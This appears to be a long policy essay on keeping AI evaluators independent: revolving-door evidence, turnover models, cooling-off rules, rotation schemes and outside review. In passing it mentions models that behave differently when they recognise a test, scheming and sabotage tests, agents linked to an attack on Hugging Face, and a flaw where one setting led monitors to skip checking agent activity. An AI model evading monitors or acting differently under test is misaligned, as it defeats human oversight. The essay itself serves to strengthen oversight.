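*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

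where *x* is how much she wants to work there, and *η* and *ε* together are what she honestly thinks the firm deserves. If *θ* is above zero, wanting the job makes her more generous, which is capture. The difficulty is that *η* and *x* may rise together. An examiner who admires a firm's work may grant it more patents and also apply for a job there, even if *θ* is zero.

The researchers therefore looked for patterns that admiration would not easily explain:

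- Examiners were also generous to firms they might have joined but didn't. Firms in the same postal area as the eventual employer had grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher.
- The effect was largest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and it shrank in recessions.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, and the location of an examiner's university predicted where she would find a job. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
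- Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. If those firms had simply sent in better applications, their patents should not have been cited less.

An examiner might be lenient without any explicit deal, because she feels it would be rude to refuse people she hopes to work with. Leniency was also easy at the Patent Office because supervisors were too busy to check most junior examiners' decisions properly.

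### Bank regulators

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, reached a different conclusion. They collected 34,064 career histories of current and former American bank regulators from a professional networking website. They compared moves into and out of regulation with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders that stop a bank from growing, that each agency issued in each state and year.

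Slightly more regulators left for the private sector when their agency was being strict, and many more people joined the agency. If regulators traded leniency for jobs, fewer should have left at such times. The researchers think the pattern fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which people join an agency to learn complicated rules, then earn more in the private sector because they understand them. On this view, regulators are tempted to make rules too complex rather than to enforce them too gently.

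The study measured how strict whole agencies were, so it can't show how an individual examiner treated the bank that later hired her. During a crackdown, banks may hire more former regulators because they need help, and some of those regulators may still have been lenient with their future employers. Lucca and colleagues call their own evidence "admittedly naïve" and say it isn't conclusive. Lucca also worked at the New York Fed, one of the agencies in the study.

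*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) reports that findings about the revolving door vary by agency, so the patent and banking results can both be right. This variation is also a good reason not to apply any one finding directly to AI.

### What a developer might reward

Whether the hope of a job at an AI developer makes an evaluator lenient or strict depends on what she thinks the developer wants. Suppose the job is worth $1 million more to her over several years than her current one, and she has a 10% chance of an offer. If a mild report would raise the chance to 13%, writing one is worth an expected $30,000 to her. If finding a serious flaw would impress the head of the safety team and raise the chance to 20%, being strict is worth an expected $100,000.

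I expect a safety team to value someone who finds real problems, because it needs to fix them. The same company's communications staff might prefer to keep those problems private. An evaluator hoping to be hired there could please both by investigating thoroughly but softening the public report. METR's softening of its public Frontier Risk Report shows that private and public accounts can differ, though nothing suggests that anyone at METR was looking for a job.

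The patent study suggests that the temptation is greatest when the industry is hiring heavily, as AI developers have been. But a shortage of skilled people also protects evaluators, because someone who could work for any of several developers or nonprofits has little reason to flatter one of them.

A version of the "schooling" explanation applies to AI too. An evaluator gains if evaluations need specialised methods that few people understand, because developers will then pay more for her experience. She may sincerely believe the methods are necessary. One check is whether a simpler test would have led to the same conclusion.

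Nobody could yet repeat the patent study with AI evaluators. It relied on about a million similar decisions, each by a named examiner, whereas AI assessments are few and mostly done by teams. Evaluators could prepare for a later study by recording who worked on each assessment, keeping the private drafts, and noting where people go when they leave.

### March's model of organisational learning

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, used a computer simulation to study how organisations balance making good use of what they already know (exploitation) against looking for something better (exploration).

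The simulated organisation has 50 members and 30 facts about the world to learn. Each fact can be thought of as a yes-or-no question, such as "Do models behave better when they recognise a test?" A member can believe yes, believe no or have no opinion. The organisation also has a "code" of accepted beliefs, with its own answer to each question. For an AI evaluator, the code might include its testing software, its checklists and its view of which risks matter.

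The simulation works like this:

1. At the start the code has no opinions and the members' beliefs are random. On average a member is right about ten questions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten.
2. In each period, members learn from the code. Wherever a member disagrees with it, she adopts its answer with probability *p*₁. A high *p*₁ means that the organisation socialises people quickly.
3. The code learns from members who have more right answers in total than it has. On each question, let *k* be the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If *k* is positive, the code changes its answer with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. When *p*₂ is 0.5 and *k* is 3, the probability is 87.5%.
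4. When March includes turnover, each member leaves with probability *p*₃ in each period, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes her place.

Nobody in the model checks the facts directly. If nobody leaves, the members and the code gradually come to agree about everything, including their mistakes, and learning stops.

Members who learn quickly from the code improve sooner, because the code is usually more accurate than they are. But the code can learn only from people who disagree with it, and fast socialisation removes disagreement. A newcomer's dissenting belief has a 1% chance of surviving two periods when *p*₁ is 0.9, and an 81% chance when *p*₁ is 0.1. March found that the organisation ended up knowing most when members learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them.

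March also found that a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the average speed. The slow learners contributed more of the new knowledge, but the fast learners got more of the benefit. So people have little personal reason to learn slowly, and an organisation that wants slow learners will probably have to reward them.

### Why moderate turnover can help

Newcomers in March's model know less, on average, than the people they replace, but they are useful because they know different things. The longest-serving members know the most, but the organizational code already contains nearly all of what they know.

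Suppose the code has correct answers to 18 of the 30 questions. A newcomer arrives with ten correct answers and learns from the code. If she ends up with 17 of the code's 18 correct answers and keeps two correct answers to questions the code gets wrong, she has 19. That is one more than the code, so the organisation can use her answers to improve it. Most newcomers will never outscore the code, but the organisation needs only a few who do.

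Very high turnover prevents this, because people leave before they have learned enough to improve on the code. A newcomer with random beliefs has less than a one in a thousand chance of being right about 19 or more questions. Even if all 50 members were new, the chance that any of them had more correct beliefs than this code would be about 4%, so there would rarely be anyone whose beliefs could improve it.

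The effect of turnover also depends on how quickly the organisation socialises people. After 20 periods, moderate turnover had improved the code when socialisation was fast (high *p*₁), because it restored some of the disagreement that socialisation had removed. When socialisation was slow (low *p*₁), the members were already varied enough, and turnover only made the code worse. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation with more realistic features, also found that a low level of turnover helps and partly makes up for strong socialisation.

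Turnover helps most when the world changes. March ran a version in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose at first and then fell until it was no better than chance, because the members had come to agree and their beliefs no longer changed with the facts. When each member had a 10% chance of leaving per period, the code's knowledge stayed at a moderate level indefinitely.

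The right answers in AI evaluation change quickly. A test that worked on last year's models may fail on models that recognise it. But unlike March's simulated members, evaluators can run a new test and find out that they were wrong, so their knowledge should not decay to chance even if nobody ever leaves.

March also assumes that an organisation updates its code from the members who know more. In AI safety it is often unclear who they are, because nobody yet knows the right answers, and an organisation might learn from its most confident or most senior people instead. The model also doesn't give a target for annual turnover, because its periods don't correspond to months or years. I think it is best used to show that turnover is valuable when the new people think differently and stay long enough to be heard.

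### Newcomers from outside the field

Newcomers in March's model start with random beliefs, so they first encounter the organisation's code when they join. He warns that turnover helps much less if recruits already think as the organisation does. This matters for AI evaluation because someone new to an organisation may have spent years in the field.

Evaluation organisations can have high staff turnover even when few new people enter the field. Suppose four organisations have 25 employees each, and in a year each loses five people and hires five, a turnover of 20%. If four of each organisation's five recruits come from the other three, only four new people have entered a field of 100, so the field's turnover is 4%. If those four come from developers' safety teams and had the same mentors as everyone else, even 4% overstates how much new thinking has arrived.

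Training programmes can have the same effect. A fellowship teaches beginners the field's methods and beliefs, so much of what March calls socialisation has already happened by the time an evaluator hires them. The fellowship is still useful, since people who have never tested a model have a lot to learn, but its graduates will bring fewer unfamiliar ideas than a statistician from a drug company.

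People who change jobs within the field should not be counted as outsiders, but they can still bring something new. A researcher from a government institute may know how to run a proper control condition, and one from a developer may know which logs to ask for. They also need less training than newcomers to the field, which matters to a small team with a deadline.

An organisation that hires outsiders should avoid teaching them its habits too quickly. It could ask a new employee to repeat an old evaluation using only the published report, and to write down everything that seems odd before her colleagues explain why they do it that way. Most of her objections will probably have good answers, but the organisation hired her to raise the few that don't, and by her sixth month she may no longer notice the problems behind them.

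### Evaluators' recorded moves and the hiring shortage

A few career moves by evaluators are public. Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she founded METR, according to Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. Ryan Greenblatt, who defended his scheming research in 2025 while at Redwood Research, now appears on METR's list of technical staff. Lawrence Chan has left METR, according to Axios.

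These moves run from developers to an evaluator, between evaluators, and out of an evaluator. They are far too few to show which direction is most common, and none involves Apollo or the government institutes. METR publishes its staff's names and roles but not their previous employers, pay or departure dates. Someone could fill many of these gaps with the bank study's method, collecting online CVs and comparing old copies of staff pages with new ones.

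METR's published staff figures show that many of its people are fairly new. It had 20 employees in March 2024, so at least 12 of the 32 technical and operations staff it now names (37.5%) must have joined since, even if nobody left. Growth has an advantage over the turnover in James March's model because the newcomers don't replace people who know more. Whether they have made METR less insular depends on how many came from outside the field.

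The pay gap between evaluators and developers matters for both incentives and learning. Salaries alone would understate it, because developers often pay partly in shares. For comparison, a US patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite this gap in patent pay as one of the main reasons examiners leave.

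Bank regulators have also found it hard to keep people. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed for three years or more, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. The typical stay was six years, but people with graduate degrees stayed about two years less than others. If AI evaluation follows the same pattern, evaluators will lose the people who are hardest to replace. METR lists 25 technical staff, so a developer that hired three would take 12% of them.

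METR's current shortage of researchers isn't new. Barnes told Filan in 2024 that evaluators also need skilled people to try out the tasks they set for models, and that some tasks are so hard that only top machine learning engineers can do them. METR once used an engineer from Anthropic, who scored nothing after spending the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed. So a developer's employee helped check a test METR designed for developers' models. That is a sensible use of scarce expertise, but it also shows how far evaluators and developers draw on the same small group of people.

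A shortage of evaluators encourages organisations to hire people they already know, because they have little time to train anyone else. Organisations can also partly cause the shortage if they require experience that only insiders have. An organisation with money but too few recruits could pay experienced people from other fields to spend six months learning the work. Some would prove unsuitable, but the rest would increase the supply of evaluators instead of moving existing ones between organisations.

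### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period is meant to weaken the incentive to please a future employer. In American banking, federal law makes senior examiners wait a year before accepting any pay from a bank they examined. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former head of one of the main banking regulators, calling for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they have regulated.

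The rule for auditors puts more of the burden on the organisations. Under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, a firm can't audit a listed company if the company's chief executive or one of its top finance officers worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. A company that hires one of its auditors for such a job too soon has to find another audit firm.

Copying the audit rule would be risky in AI. A listed company must have an auditor, so it gains little by disqualifying one. An AI developer usually doesn't have to use an evaluator, and could get rid of a tough one for a year by hiring one of the evaluator's staff. The banking rule is safer because it restricts only the person who moves.

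Even that rule would restrict an AI evaluator more than it restricts a bank examiner. America has thousands of banks, so an examiner barred from joining one can still join many others. METR has worked with five developers, and someone who had helped to assess them all would have few frontier developers left to join. A talented engineer who knows this may decide not to become an evaluator.

Researchers who study the revolving door warn that restricting job moves could do harm, even when they find evidence of capture. Tabakovic and Wollmann say their results don't by themselves justify restricting examiners' later jobs. Restrictions could deter talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a good job later may make examiners work harder. Kempf thinks that stopping analysts from moving to banks, without changing how they are paid, might make ratings worse. Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving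 Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports a similar warning from Lucca and colleagues about attracting and keeping the best regulators.

Developers may also want cooling-off periods to protect their intellectual property, and Charnock and colleagues suggest writing them into embedded evaluators' contracts for that purpose. Such a rule would mainly stop an evaluator from taking one developer's secrets to a rival, whereas a rule to protect independence would stop her from joining the developer she had assessed. An evaluator subject to both could be barred from almost every frontier developer, so anyone drafting such a contract should state the purpose of each restriction.

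A fair compromise would be to require only people who led an assessment or approved its conclusions to wait six months to a year before joining the developer they assessed. The employer they are leaving could pay them during the wait. If that cost $250,000 per person, ten departures would cost $2.5 million, or about 3.5% of the $71 million that METR's donors committed over six months. The developer should not provide the money, since that would give them the reward of the new job early.

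A waiting period delays a move to a developer but doesn't remove the hope of one, so evaluators also need a rule that applies before anyone leaves. Someone who applies for a job at a developer, or replies to its recruiter, should tell her manager and stop working on that developer's assessment the same day. This is a small burden, and it covers the weeks when the temptation is strongest. The rule would miss people who are only hoping for a job, and the patent examiners' generosity to firms they never joined suggests that hope alone can bias a judgment. For these people, the best protection is to have a colleague with no interest in the job check their conclusions and compare the private draft with the public one.

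## Setting up rotation

An evaluator who doesn't want a job at a developer can still become too close to it after assessing it for years. The usual remedy is rotation, which replaces the person or organisation assessing a developer after a set time. Rotation always loses some knowledge, and in a field as small as AI evaluation it can end up moving the same few people between the same few companies.

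### Who moves, and after how long

Rotating individuals breaks up friendships with the developer's staff, but the replacement usually comes from the same employer, with the same methods and funders. Changing only a team's leader is less disruptive, because everyone else keeps what they know. However, the new leader then has to ask the longest-serving members what matters, and they may have lost the most scepticism.

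Replacing the whole evaluating organisation brings in different methods. An evaluator that must leave next year whatever it writes also has less financial incentive to please the client. But this option loses the most knowledge, and only a handful of organisations could take over.

Other professions already have limits:

- In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years and stay away for another five.
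- In the European Union, the main audit partners can serve for seven years and must then take a three-year break.
- The EU also limits audit firms, normally to ten years followed by a four-year break, although member states can allow extensions. The United States has no such limit for firms.
- The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants and has long limited them to about seven years at one site.

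These limits are too long to copy directly, because an embedded evaluator spends much more time at a company each year than an audit partner does. Suppose a partner spends 40 days a year with a client, or 200 days over the five years the American limit allows. An evaluator who works at a developer for 220 days a year reaches that total in about eleven months, so a twelve-month posting is already close to the American limit in days of contact.

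The break should be long enough for someone else to do a proper evaluation. At a minimum, the successor should have time to publish a full report before the previous evaluator can return. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, so a few weeks would be too short.

### Auditors who return to the same factory

The best measurement of how familiarity affects audits comes from factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The suppliers made goods for multinational companies that required them to follow a code of conduct, and one large auditing firm did all the audits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

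Factories probably fix problems between visits, since a factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first. But the researchers compared each factory with itself and allowed for the number of earlier audits, so this shouldn't explain the gap. The auditing firm also said it assigned people mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. That isn't random, and the researchers accept that something they didn't measure could still have affected the results.

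The 4% is a net figure, because a returning auditor already knows where the factory keeps its records, which should help her find more. Teams with returning auditors still reported less, and Short and colleagues can't say why. She may have become friendly with the managers, or she may have rechecked last year's problems and not looked elsewhere. Sending her to another factory would address both possible causes. If nobody else is available, giving her a different part of the same factory to inspect might at least get her to look beyond last year's problems.

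General experience had the opposite effect. Teams whose longest-serving member had spent more time in the job reported more violations, although the gain shrank as tenure grew. Each extra course the best-trained member had taken also added about 0.14 reported violations. A good rotation rule therefore keeps experienced people in the profession and moves them between sites.

Who paid for the audit mattered more than familiarity. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did. An evaluation organisation that can manage only one reform this year should probably start by changing who pays. But rotation is often easier, and Short and colleagues advise companies to consider requiring it. Few of the managers they interviewed at auditing firms worried about sending the same person back, and several said that doing so made the audit quicker and cheaper.

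Familiarity is more useful in AI evaluation than in factory auditing, because an AI evaluator may need weeks to learn how a developer monitors its agents, while a new factory auditor can spot a locked fire exit on her first morning. It may also do more damage, because an embedded evaluator meets the developer's staff every day and a factory auditor only visits. The study is good evidence that familiarity can lead auditors to report less, but the effect in AI could be much larger or smaller.

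### The cost of being new

Research on financial audit gives a reason not to rotate too often. Studies of compulsory rotation have mixed results, and some found that audits are worse early in a new engagement. A new auditor doesn't yet know which parts of the business to worry about, so she relies more on what its managers tell her and can end up deferring to them, as an auditor who has grown familiar with them can.

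It is unclear how long an embedded evaluator needs to become useful. During METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing one setting made the company's system mislabel the activity of AI agents, so that the monitors were much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to Charnock and colleagues. That knowledge clearly mattered, but one person picked up enough of it in three weeks to find the flaw.

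A made-up example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an evaluator finds 40% of the flaws present in her first quarter at a developer, 60% in her second, 70% in her third and 75% in her fourth. After that, her rate falls by four percentage points each quarter as her scepticism fades. Her average is 61% over a twelve-month posting, 64% over eighteen months and 63% over two years.

The length of the posting makes little difference in this example. If a good handover from her predecessor raised her first quarter from 40% to 55%, the average for a twelve-month posting would rise to 65%, which is higher than a posting of any length would reach without one. Real figures would differ, but an organisation might gain more from improving its handovers than from debating whether postings should last twelve or eighteen months.

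### Banks that alternate between supervisors

Many American banks have two supervisors, one from their state and one from the federal government. A 1994 law led the two to take turns examining a bank, every 12 or 18 months depending on its size. The rotation was meant to reduce paperwork, but it also created a natural experiment, because neither the bank nor the supervisors chose which supervisor would come next.

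*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares how federal and state supervisors rated the same banks in examinations from 1996 to 2010. Three of the four researchers also wrote the study of bank regulators' careers. Supervisors rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), and only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the alternation. Federal supervisors made 62% of the downgrades and 45% of the upgrades. The average rating got worse after federal examinations and partly recovered after state ones.

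The gap was widest for the quality of a bank's management, where supervisors have the most room for judgement. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal supervision, and there are signs that some began tidying their accounts shortly before the federal examiners arrived.

State regulators objected to the research. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that they disputed some of the data and complained that two of the researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners the research found to be tougher. The state supervisors' association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on their working paper. American Banker had quoted 65% as the share of downgrades that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made at the state banks it supervises, and the 2013 draft put it at 60%, a small change that still leaves the federal side tougher.

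Tougher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, which suggests that their ratings were too generous. But Agarwal and colleagues also found that state supervisors went easier on banks when local unemployment was high, and a weak local economy can cause banks to fail whoever supervises them. *Inconsistent Regulators* is a little more careful in its published abstract than in the draft, saying that inconsistent supervision "may" make regulation less effective.

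The study compares supervisors with different employers and doesn't measure what happens when one person stays too long. It suggests that in AI, alternating a strict evaluator with a lenient one can be worse than keeping the strict one. Suppose a strict evaluator has a 60% chance of catching a serious flaw in a given year and a lenient one has a 30% chance. If they take turns, the average chance is 45%, compared with 60% if the strict one stays. If both examine the developer every year and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one catches the flaw is 1 − (0.4 × 0.7), or 72%. Agarwal and colleagues report a similar pattern in banking, where supervision was more lenient when supervisors took turns than when the tougher one examined the bank every time.

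Rotation between organisations needs a minimum standard that all of them meet. A fixed schedule matters just as much. If a developer can decide when an evaluator's turn ends and who comes next, it can use rotation as a respectable way to get rid of a tough evaluator.

### Fifteen people or thirty

If five developers each host three embedded evaluators on twelve-month postings, the same fifteen people can fill every post indefinitely. Every January, the three evaluators at each developer move to the next one, and those at the fifth move to the first.

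In this rotation, no evaluator stays at a developer for more than a year or returns until she has been away for four years, a longer break than the EU requires of its audit partners. Yet after a decade the same 15 people would have done every assessment at all five companies, and each evaluator would still be checking work by people she has known for years. If all 15 trained together and share a blind spot, they would bring it to every company.

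A break away from all developers requires more people:

people needed = posts × (length of posting + length of break) / length of posting

| Posting | Break from all developers | People needed for 15 posts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | None | 15 |
| 12 months | 6 months | 23 |
| 12 months | 12 months | 30 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 23 |

A break as long as the posting always doubles the number of people needed, in this case from 15 to 30. That is more than METR's whole technical staff. If each person cost $400,000 a year, the extra 15 would cost $6 million a year, a small part of METR's recent funding. Finding 15 more people who can do the job is harder than paying them.

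The break also matters because developers may well refuse to host someone who was reading a rival's internal documents last week, and that alone might make the circle of 15 fail. After a year away, much of what an evaluator knows about the rival will be out of date.

Thirty people can still be a closed group, so they need to spend the break learning other ways of working, such as through a few months with a bank regulator or an aircraft safety team. It would also help to reserve three of the 15 postings each year for people who have never been embedded at a developer, which would bring in 30 new people over a decade, as many as the original pool. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors, which could help an organisation recognise competent auditors it doesn't already know.

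### A workable design for a small pool

The agreement should set the dates of each posting before the evaluators arrive. This is still easy to arrange at the end of 2026, because no evaluator has worked inside a developer long enough to resent leaving. The developer could object to a particular replacement on security grounds, but it shouldn't be able to shorten or extend a posting.

Replacing one evaluator at a time preserves most of the team's knowledge. With three evaluators on twelve-month postings, one could leave every four months. After each change, the team would have a newcomer, someone with four months' experience and someone with eight. If all three were replaced together, nobody on the new team would know where anything was, and for a few weeks the developer could more easily make changes it would rather not discuss.

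When rotation is staggered, newcomers may simply learn the team's opinions. To avoid this, a new evaluator could spend her first week or two listing her concerns, with access to her colleagues' factual notes but not their conclusions.

Her predecessor should leave a written handover that covers:

1. how the main systems work, and where to find the logs and documents;
2. which of the developer's claims the team has tested and which it has taken on trust;
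3. every unresolved recommendation, with the evidence that would show the developer has dealt with it;
4. questions that the developer has declined to answer or has answered only in part;
5. the predecessor's own conclusions, in a separate document for the newcomer to open after writing her list.

The claims taken on trust are probably the most valuable part, because a figure that someone once accepted from an engineer without checking it can look like an established fact after two or three changes of staff.

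The NRC (2026) typically allows about three months of overlap between outgoing and incoming resident inspectors at nuclear fuel plants. That is reasonable for a posting of several years, but it would take up a quarter of a twelve-month posting. Two weeks would be closer to the NRC's proportion. Overlap also increases the number of people needed, which is another reason to keep it short and put the effort into the written notes.

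The NRC also requires these inspectors to inspect another site for at least a week each year, to make them more objective. An AI evaluator probably couldn't spend a week at a rival developer without causing a legal dispute, but she could spend it at a government institute, testing a public model with people who have never met the staff at the developer she usually evaluates.

Rotation still leaves an evaluator at the developer for a year, and one New York Fed supervisor thought that capture had set in within three weeks. Charnock et al. therefore suggest that non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings, particularly where an organisation has too few staff to rotate. Nuclear inspection has a similar safeguard. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* records that feedback from the industry and internal reviews had shown a continuing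 need for managers to oversee the on-site work of NRC staff.

These reviewers need to see evidence as well as the finished report. They could pick five issues that the embedded team has closed and ask what persuaded it to close each one. A reviewer who doesn't socialize with the developer's engineers will find it easier to say that an explanation isn't good enough. It would also make sense for one of these reviewers, rather than the embedded team's leader, to approve the report.

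Security rules can make rotation harder. Developers may require evaluators to use company laptops and leave their notes in the building. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but they prevent outside colleagues from checking the notes and may let the developer read what an evaluator writes for a successor. The agreement should give named reviewers and successors access to the notes, if necessary in a locked room at the developer's offices, and deny it to the developer's staff.

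The auditing organisation could change every three years or so, if another qualified one exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia when one auditing organisation lacks some of the necessary expertise. The same arrangement could ease a changeover. The incoming organisation could hire one specialist from the outgoing one for a few months to answer questions, as long as she has no say over the conclusions.

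### Signs that rotation is failing

Most of the evidence needed to judge a rotation scheme comes from staff lists, dated findings and the handover notes. These are the main warning signs:

- The same names keep coming back. If nobody new has joined the pool in two years, the scheme is only changing the clients.
- Newcomers find old flaws. A new evaluator who finds ten problems may just be looking at a system that changed last month. If eight of the ten were already there during her predecessor's posting, the predecessor had probably stopped noticing or stopped asking.
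- Newcomers find nothing. This is reassuring if they wrote their own list before reading the team's conclusions. If they didn't, they may have inherited the conclusions along with the desk.
- Findings follow the evaluator more than the model. Objections that rise every time one organisation arrives and fall every time it leaves suggest that the organisations have different standards, as the bank supervisors did.
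- Exceptions become normal. An extension for someone in the middle of an important investigation may be justified, but the people a developer most wants to keep can always be in the middle of something.
- Moves follow criticism. If evaluators tend to leave early after harsh reports, the developer may be influencing the schedule.
- Unresolved recommendations vanish when staff change. Comparing the lists before and after each handover takes an hour.
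- People end up in posts that don't suit them. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* cites a survey in which 19% of respondents felt that the NRC did not properly consider expertise and experience when it assigned resident inspectors. The article's author, who taught one type of reactor at the NRC's training centre, recalls a new graduate who did very well on his course and was promptly sent to inspect the other type.
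- Experienced people leave because they are tired of moving. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2025) sets out indicators of how well the agency recruits and keeps resident inspectors. An AI evaluator could start with the number of applicants for each posting and the share of people who agree to a second one. If that share falls, longer postings may be better than losing the people who know how to do the work.

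## Arranging review by real outsiders

Rotation changes which evaluator assesses a developer, but the new evaluator may have the same mentors, funders and testing software as the old one. Outside review adds someone from outside the evaluator's circle to check the evaluator's work. It can cost almost nothing or as much as a second evaluation, and its value depends on which of these connections the reviewer does not share.

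### Three ways of being outside

A reviewer can be an outsider because she belongs to a different professional network, uses different methods, or doesn't depend on the developer. Someone from a different network has had other teachers, colleagues and friends, so she has no particular reason to trust the people whose work she is reading. Someone with different methods asks questions that the evaluators never learned to ask. A reviewer is independent if the developer can't affect her income, her career or her ability to do the work.

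It is easy to meet one of these conditions and fail another:

| Reviewer | Different network | Different methods | No dependence on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture, which has a joint business group with Anthropic | Mostly | Unclear | No |
| A retired member of the developer's safety team, with no shares or contracts | No | No | Yes |
| A psychologist who tests models through an ordinary paid account | Yes | Yes | No, because the company can close her account |
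| A drug-trial statistician, paid by a foundation, who reads published transcripts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adan and colleagues found the psychologist's problem in twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. African researchers designed some of the tests for local languages and settings. But where they did not also control the computing power, data, funding and model access, they were at most partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as a condition of independence. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat someone as independent just because she is far away.

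The right kind of outsider depends on what has gone wrong. If evaluators are going easy on a developer to keep their access, they need a reviewer who doesn't want access. If they all learned the same faulty way to test for scheming, a reviewer with different methods will help more, even if the developer pays her. Two reviewers can also make up for each other's weaknesses, as when a retired safety researcher who knows which logs to ask for works with a statistician who has no former colleagues in the field to protect.

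### Publishing transcripts and repeating tests

The easiest form of review to arrange is to let strangers look at the evidence. An evaluator can publish the instructions she gave the model, its full responses, the code that scored them and the number of runs, including any she threw out. Herb Terrace was able to discover that trainers were prompting his chimpanzee because he had recordings of their sessions. Readers can't make that kind of check when a report prints only three striking transcripts out of 2,000.

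Publishing every transcript can be unwise, because developers might train new models on the test, and some answers about biology could help someone make a weapon. Publishing a random sample is a reasonable compromise. If the scoring code has misjudged 5% of the transcripts, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one error, though a reader still has to recognise it. Someone other than the evaluator should draw the sample.

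Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the material, so it can be worth paying a second team to repeat the work. If the team runs the same code on the same model, it can find mistakes in how the evaluators carried out the test. Designing a new test of the same claim costs more but can also show that the original method was wrong. Either way, the developer has to preserve the exact version of the model.

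The teams should agree beforehand on how many runs to do. Suppose the first team's model passes a test 30 times out of 100 and the second team's passes 42 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, so the results may not reflect a real disagreement. With 400 runs each and the same percentages, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators record a plan before testing begins, with the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they would need to reach a conclusion. The evaluators would also document any later changes to the plan. A second team could then see which results the evaluators had set out to look for and which they noticed afterwards, and concentrate on repeating the unplanned results, which are more likely to be flukes. Kalkar and colleagues would also reserve part of a common fund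 for replications, which neither the funders nor the original evaluators could veto.

### Panels and adversarial collaboration

A standing panel would read the plan and report for every major evaluation. Its members would come from fields with decades of work on similar problems. A measurement specialist would ask whether a test of "sabotage" measures sabotage or just obedience to odd instructions. A statistician would ask what the result was compared with, and whether the team would have reported the opposite result just as prominently.

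An accident investigator would be more interested in the organisation. After the attack on Hugging Face, she might have asked who at OpenAI could have seen the agents' activity during the nine days before the company linked them to the attack.

Panels are fairly cheap because members don't need to run anything. Six people each working ten days a year at $2,000 a day would cost $120,000 annually. Panels are most useful before testing starts, when adding a control condition takes an afternoon, because adding one afterwards may mean redoing the evaluation.

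A panel that helped design a test is poorly placed to judge the result. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, has separate research and review committees. According to Kalkar and colleagues, they assess projects independently of the sponsors and of each other. An AI panel could divide its members in the same way. It would also need fixed terms, because members who socialize with the evaluators for years become less independent of them.

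In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree in advance which results would count against each of them. It suits disputes in which both sides keep publishing papers without changing their minds. In the dispute over scheming research, for example, Apollo Research and its critics at the UK AI Security Institute could test a current model 300 times each with an emphatic instruction to achieve its goal, an ordinary one, and none. If one side predicted sabotage in at least 10% of runs with the ordinary instruction and the other predicted 1% or less, a result of 4% would count against both.

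Such a project could take months of senior researchers' time and would need a referee both sides trust. It also can't correct a mistake that both sides make. For example, if neither side notices that the scoring code is faulty, they will agree on the wrong number.

### A second evaluator that someone else chooses

A full second assessment is the most expensive form of review, and a developer that chooses both evaluators could pick two lenient ones. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the choice to the administrator of a common fund. The administrator would appoint one or more approved organisations that had no part in the original evaluation to examine a disputed finding or carry out an additional assessment. The idea comes from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require a firm to pay for a review by an independent expert. The proposal is stricter than the British system, in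 which the firm sometimes appoints the expert.

Suppose an evaluator writes ten harsh reports and ten mild ones, and two of each are wrong. If second assessments happen only when a developer complains, they may correct the two wrong harsh reports but will leave the two wrong mild ones in place. The administrator should therefore also send some randomly chosen mild reports for review.

When an administrator picks the next name on an approved list, the developer doesn't choose the reviewer, but the reviewer may have trained with the original evaluator. The instructions for the second assessment should specify a reviewer with a different background and, where possible, a different method.

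### What current rules require

The European Union has a Code of Practice to help developers comply with its AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. Appendix 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to test their own models and also have independent external evaluators test them.

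There are two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as one that has already been assessed or was on the market before the Code. It can also go without them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that finds no one must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

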